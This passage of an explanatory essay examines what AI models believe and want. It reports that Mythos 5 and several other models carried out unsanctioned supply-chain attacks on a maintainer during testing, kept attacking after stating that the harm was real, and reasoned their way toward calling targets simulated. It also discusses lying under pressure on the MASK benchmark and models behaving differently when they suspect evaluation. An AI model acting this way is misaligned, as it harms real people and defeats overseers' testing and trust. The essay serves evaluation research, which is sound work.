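The run is good evidence that Mythos 5 was pursuing a goal. Creating fake accounts makes sense only as a way to get the code accepted, and submitting the code makes sense only as a way to get the data. The model also kept going when it needed a person's approval. However, the testers had assigned the goal, so the run doesn't show that the model had a lasting goal of its own, such as breaking into computers. Testers could check for such a goal by replaying the run and giving the model the data halfway through. If it was attacking only to get the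 data, it should then abandon the attack.

The run says even less about what the model believed. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the test. It may have thought that it was harming nobody. It may also have been willing to harm real people, and used the word as an excuse. In terms of expected utility, attacking is worthwhile when

$$g>p\,h,$$

where $g$ is the value of getting closer to the data, $p$ is the credence that the target is a real person and $h$ is how bad it would be to harm one. A low $p$ and a low $h$ both explain the attack, just as a low credence and risk aversion both explain the refused bet. In August, UK AISI's researchers were still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

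Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, changed $p$ by taking a summary of the run from just before the model submitted the code and adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. For each version of the summary, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the internet, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

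After about four additions, more than half of the model's answers described an attack as harmful and outside the test. But the model continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. If it had attacked only because it doubted that the maintainer was real, the extra evidence should have made attacks less common.

The belief the model stated when asked may still have played no part while it was working. The models in these experiments mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. A difficult task may not force the model to consider harm the way a direct question does. In that case, the model's belief would guide its answers but not its actions, and so would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may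 have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

They also found signs of what they call motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 noticed a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and often concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors were random, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. However, the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have been slower to notice bad arguments for the correct conclusion.

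The replays have an unavoidable weakness. The maintainer really was simulated this time, so a model that suspected a test would have been right, even if its stated reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it was too aware of being in a simulation.

An explicit instruction had much more effect than the facts. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 additions, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, down from all of them. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the drop is large either way. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have been more sensitive to whether an attack was forbidden than to whether it would hurt someone. An agent that cared mainly about completing its assignment within the rules would behave this way.

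Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in separate simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

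These rates do not measure how often models would do this in ordinary use. In four other incidents, a faulty setup connected Claude to the real internet although its instructions said that it was in a simulation. Unlike in the UK AISI incident, the testers themselves had given the model a false belief about where it was. Anthropic then searched a large collection of transcripts for similar cases. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged and found no others of similar severity.

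## What the answers mean for deploying models safely

A company that deploys a model has to predict how the model will behave with real users, and many of those predictions depend on what it believes or wants. To say that a model lied, we need to know what it believed. Before letting a model decide which patients to test for a disease, we need to know whether it acts on the probabilities it reports.

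### Lying depends on what the model believes

A model that says something false may be lying or mistaken. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test to tell lies from mistakes. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker wants someone else to accept as true. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie.

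Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact that researchers can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

1. A prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. For example, it might ask for a press statement that would be more persuasive if poverty were lower.
2. The researchers ask about the same fact three times in neutral prompts. For yes-or-no facts, they add two questions about related details.
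3. Another language model works out what each answer commits the first model to, and a program compares the results. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do cases in which the neutral answers are inconsistent.

Ren and colleagues list lying rates of 27% to 63% for ten models, all from March 2025 or earlier. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate about facts (correlation 0.87) but not more honest (correlation −0.60).

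The scoring may explain part of the second figure, because a model without a consistent belief cannot lie under this definition. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs in 50% of cases and a large one in 90%, and both lie in 40% of the cases where they have them. The small model's overall lying rate is then 20% and the large one's is 36%. The larger models tested did give consistent answers more often. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem in some of their analyses by leaving out the cases without a consistent belief.

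If the neutral answer does not match what the model believes, the verdict can be wrong in either direction. These are some possibilities for a model under pressure to say that the poverty rate was below 5%:

| Actual belief | Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | MASK verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Below 5% | Lie | Lie |
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Below 5% | Honest | Lie |
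| Below 5% | Above 5% | Below 5% | Lie | Honest but mistaken |

The second row could describe a model that learned in fine-tuning to give a convenient answer to every direct question. The third could describe a model that changed its belief because of the scenario. Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that present new evidence, but playing a role may also change how a model represents what is true. Repeating the neutral questions catches random errors, but it would catch neither of these problems.

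One of the six categories of examples has no neutral questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that in this category the prompt privately gives the model the relevant facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. The verdict therefore rests on the assumption that the model believed those facts. The test also treats belief as all or nothing, so a model gets the same verdict whether it contradicts a claim it holds with 55% credence or one it holds with 99%.

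Ren and colleagues checked the automatic verdicts against 150 examples they had labelled by hand, and the two agreed 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers once the pressure was gone, and its reports matched the verdicts 83.6% of the time. This shows that the neutral answers are fairly repeatable. But GPT-4o may have judged its earlier statements afresh, so the match doesn't show that it knew they were false when it made them.

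A better check would be to look for a choice that depends on the truth, in the same conversation as the suspected lie. Suppose a model writes in a press statement that poverty was below 5%, then sets the budget for a food programme. If it budgets for a poverty rate of about 11%, it probably did not believe what it wrote.

### A well-calibrated model that makes bad decisions

Suppose a clinic lets a model decide who should be tested for chronic kidney disease. An unnecessary test costs $100 and a missed case costs $900, so testing is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease is above 10%. The model puts the chance at 15% for each of 1,000 patients, and 150 of them turn out to have the disease. But it decides as if the chance were 6%, so it orders no tests. The missed cases cost $135,000, while testing everyone would have cost $85,000 in unnecessary tests. Its decisions therefore cost an extra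 $50,000, and 150 patients get treatment late.

If the clinic had checked the model's stated probabilities only against the patients' diagnoses, it would have found them perfectly calibrated. The clinic also needed to compare those probabilities with the model's decisions. In simple tasks like this one, the most capable models choose largely in line with the probabilities they state, but a clinic would have to check that for its own model and for the consequences of errors in its own setting.

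A decision this simple also has an easy remedy. The model can output the probability, and an ordinary program can order a test whenever it is above 10%. This does not help with an agent that makes hundreds of small decisions whose downsides nobody has written down.

### When to delegate without knowing what a model believes

People often delegate to someone whose beliefs and motives they don't fully know, such as a financial adviser. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when it is rational to delegate to an AI system under the same uncertainty. Levinstein, a co-author, presented these conditions alongside the four criteria for belief in a talk, *Belief and trust in AI* (2026), as a way to decide whether to trust a system whose internal states remain uncertain.

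The conditions are very demanding if the user wants to hand over every possible decision. Suppose first that the agent shares the user's values. Delegating is then never worse, by the user's own lights, exactly when the user has what philosophers call total trust:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X\mid \mathbb{E}(X)\ge t]\ \ge\ t \quad\text{for every quantity } X \text{ and number } t.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is your expectation as the user and $\mathbb{E}$ is the agent's. If you learn that the agent expects an investment to return at least $50, you must expect at least $50 too, but you don't have to adopt its exact estimate. In an example from the post *Local Trust*, learning that Alice is at least 75% confident of rain makes you 75% confident, but learning that she is exactly 75% confident makes you only 70% confident.

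If the agent's values may differ from the user's, she must also agree with its ranking of actions once she knows its beliefs and values. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating every decision requires nearly perfect alignment. Their proof assumes that the user and the agent both maximise expected utility, which language models do only approximately. They think the problem can only be harder with a system whose reasoning is less orderly and harder to inspect.

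Delegating a narrow range of decisions requires much less. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of rain, and you know that the agent will say 60% if it is going to rain and 40% if it is not. Someone will offer a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price you don't yet know. At 50 cents, the agent will buy only if it is going to rain. At 90 cents, it will never buy, although you would if you heard it say 60%, because you would then know it was going to rain. Even so, you never do worse by letting the agent decide than by deciding without its information.

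An agent that sometimes chooses badly can also be worth using if it does better on average than the person would alone. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, the agent falls just short of this. Opening a box gives Alice −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding, but he values an opened box either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. If he decides for her, she gets about 1.92 on average, slightly less than if she always opened the box, because his different values outweigh his extra knowledge.

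Whether to delegate also depends on what the agent is able to do, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes and can earn 0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two better boxes, which raises the average to 1.90. Alice should delegate to him even if he charges her 1. But greater reach can also make things worse, for instance if an AI system can manipulate people in ways that its user cannot.

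To compare agents that face different problems, Herrmann and colleagues use a score that counts every missed gain as a loss. This score can rank the agents wrongly. An agent that takes half of a series of bets worth 3 each earns an average of 1.5 per bet offered, but it scores worse than an agent that earns an average of 1 by taking every bet in a series worth 1 each. Comparing average payoffs directly is safer.

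The clinic needs to know which decisions its model would make and how they would turn out, but it doesn't need to find out whether the model really believes 6% or 15%. It could have the model record its decisions for several hundred patients while doctors continued to decide, test all of those patients, and compare the costs. Herrmann and colleagues also consider learning by trial and error, sometimes delegating and sometimes not, but they think this is less suitable when a single mistake could have very bad consequences.

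### Is a coherent model safer?

A coherent model is easier to check. If one credence explains many of its choices, testers can measure that credence with a few questions and use it to predict the other choices. Correcting the credence should then correct all the choices that depend on it. Andrews points out that estimating a model's utility function is most useful where its choices are coherent enough for a utility function to describe them.

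However, coherence can also make bad goals more harmful. For example, a model that gives investment advice might tend to recommend funds with high fees, costing a client $200 each time. If the bias appears with only one in four ways of wording a question, 1,000 clients lose about $50,000. If the model is coherent and always shows the bias, they lose $200,000. But the coherent model's bias is easier to detect, because an auditor who tries only one wording will always find it, compared with a quarter of the time for the other model.

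In this example, coherence is safer if the company audits the model before deployment and fixes what it finds. It is more dangerous if the model recognises the audit and has a lasting goal that hiding the bias would serve, because the model would then pass and the clients would lose the full $200,000. A model with a lasting goal may also have a reason to resist correction, since it is less likely to achieve that goal if developers give it a different one.

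Whether developers should train for coherence therefore depends on what they want to be coherent. Training a model to combine its own probability estimates with the costs a user specifies lets the user choose the goal. That seems sensible for medical screening, as long as the estimates are accurate. Training a model to have one consistent set of preferences about everything, including its own replacement, could give it lasting goals that nobody has examined. Developers could use Andrews's penalties for either purpose, but Andrews stresses that they don't replace training and evaluation aimed at good goals. Some researchers, including Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, doubt that rational choice is the right standard for language models.

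Models will probably become more coherent even without such training, because developers have many other reasons to want accurate models. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded models for accurate forecasts of real events and found that the forecasts also became more consistent.

### Do answers to questionnaires predict what agents do?

Many safety tests describe an imaginary situation and ask a model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that we can learn little from these answers about how the same model behaves when it works as an agent. They apply this criticism to the study that fitted utility functions to choices between outcomes such as a kayak and a fall in poverty.

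A questionnaire and a real deployment can present the same situation very differently. In the questionnaire, the model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it would. A real agent in that company might see a fire safety policy, a folder of files, messages about lunch and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to notice that the email concerned its own replacement, think of copying itself, and carry out the plan over many steps. It would also have tools and memory that the model answering the questionnaire lacks.

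Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite several studies in which models' behaviour did not carry over from chat to agentic tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to a misaligned model, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

A questionnaire could still be informative if the model could predict its own behaviour. Models do have some self-knowledge. Some models that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code could describe this tendency without being trained to describe it. But to answer accurately, a model would have to predict what it would do with tools it is not using, from a description that leaves out most of the details, and then report its prediction honestly. Rare but disastrous behaviour would be especially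 hard to predict.

However, Ren and colleagues found that models which preferred honest outcomes in a questionnaire also lied less on MASK. The correlation was about −0.52, even when they included cases without consistent beliefs. This shows that stated preferences can predict behaviour in a different test, although neither test involved an agent with tools. In Jaipersaud and Creager's study, changing the setting of the conflicts greatly changed how often the model did harm, but the same conflicts mostly remained the most likely to lead to harm. A questionnaire may therefore help testers choose which situations to examine, even if they cannot use it to estimate how often harm will occur.

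*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that what models say about themselves can predict their behaviour only when the questions concern that specific behaviour, the questions and the behaviour occur in the same session, and the behaviour doesn't depend much on context. The last two conditions often don't hold in deployment, and according to the paper, ignoring them could lead to misleading safety certifications.

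Questionnaires may fail to predict a model's behaviour even when they ask about traits chosen for language models instead of traits borrowed from human psychology. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) asked 100 questions about such traits and compared the answers with 2,500 samples of the models' open-ended responses. The answers matched behaviour only for verbosity. For responsiveness, they had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings by AI judges but only 0.18 with ratings by people, so a developer who relied on AI judges could think a questionnaire was much better than it was.

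The criticism is much weaker when the test closely resembles the job. The clinic's model reads a record and answers a question in both the test and its job. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that questionnaires may work for narrow risks in chat, and they call their evidence about agents preliminary. They suggest checking a test on models that developers have deliberately trained to misbehave. If the test doesn't detect the misbehavior when these models work with various tools and instructions, its results should not reassure anyone about other models.

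Even a realistic test can mislead if the model suspects it is being tested and behaves better as a result. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a new model, when tested before its release, usually considered that it might be in an evaluation. This is a more serious problem for tests of sabotage or deception than for the clinic's test, since a model has no obvious reason to change its estimate of someone's kidney disease because it is being tested.

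### What a developer could require before deployment

Developers can set useful requirements without first deciding whether models have beliefs in the full philosophical sense:

| Requirement | Test that supports it |
|---|---|
| The model's decisions follow from the probabilities it states. | Ask for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, using several wordings, and check how well one predicts the other, as Smolin and Wilder do. |
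| The model acts on the costs that the user sets. | Change the costs in the prompt and estimate from its decisions which costs it is acting on. |
| Using the model gives better results than the current process. | Record its decisions on real cases while people continue to decide, then compare the outcomes. |
| The model does not lie under pressure. | Run a test like MASK, and use the model's choices to check the beliefs it reports. |
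| The model respects limits when it works as an agent. | Run the whole system with its real tools on tasks where breaking a rule would help, after confirming that the test catches models trained to break rules. |

The first three requirements matter most for the clinic. An assistant that talks to customers should also meet the fourth, and an agent that can change files or contact people should meet the fifth. Reading beliefs from a network's internal activity could provide extra evidence, but it is not yet reliable enough to be a requirement by itself.

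The agent tests cannot rule out rare harm. If an agent causes no serious harm in 300 independent test runs, its true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1%, even if it behaves the same way in use as in testing. At 100,000 tasks a month, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 serious incidents. A developer should therefore also limit what the agent can do without a person's approval, monitor it in use, and repeat the tests whenever the model, its tools or its instructions change. Stating prohibitions explicitly is a further precaution that takes little effort, and it greatly reduced attacks in replays of the July 2026 incident.
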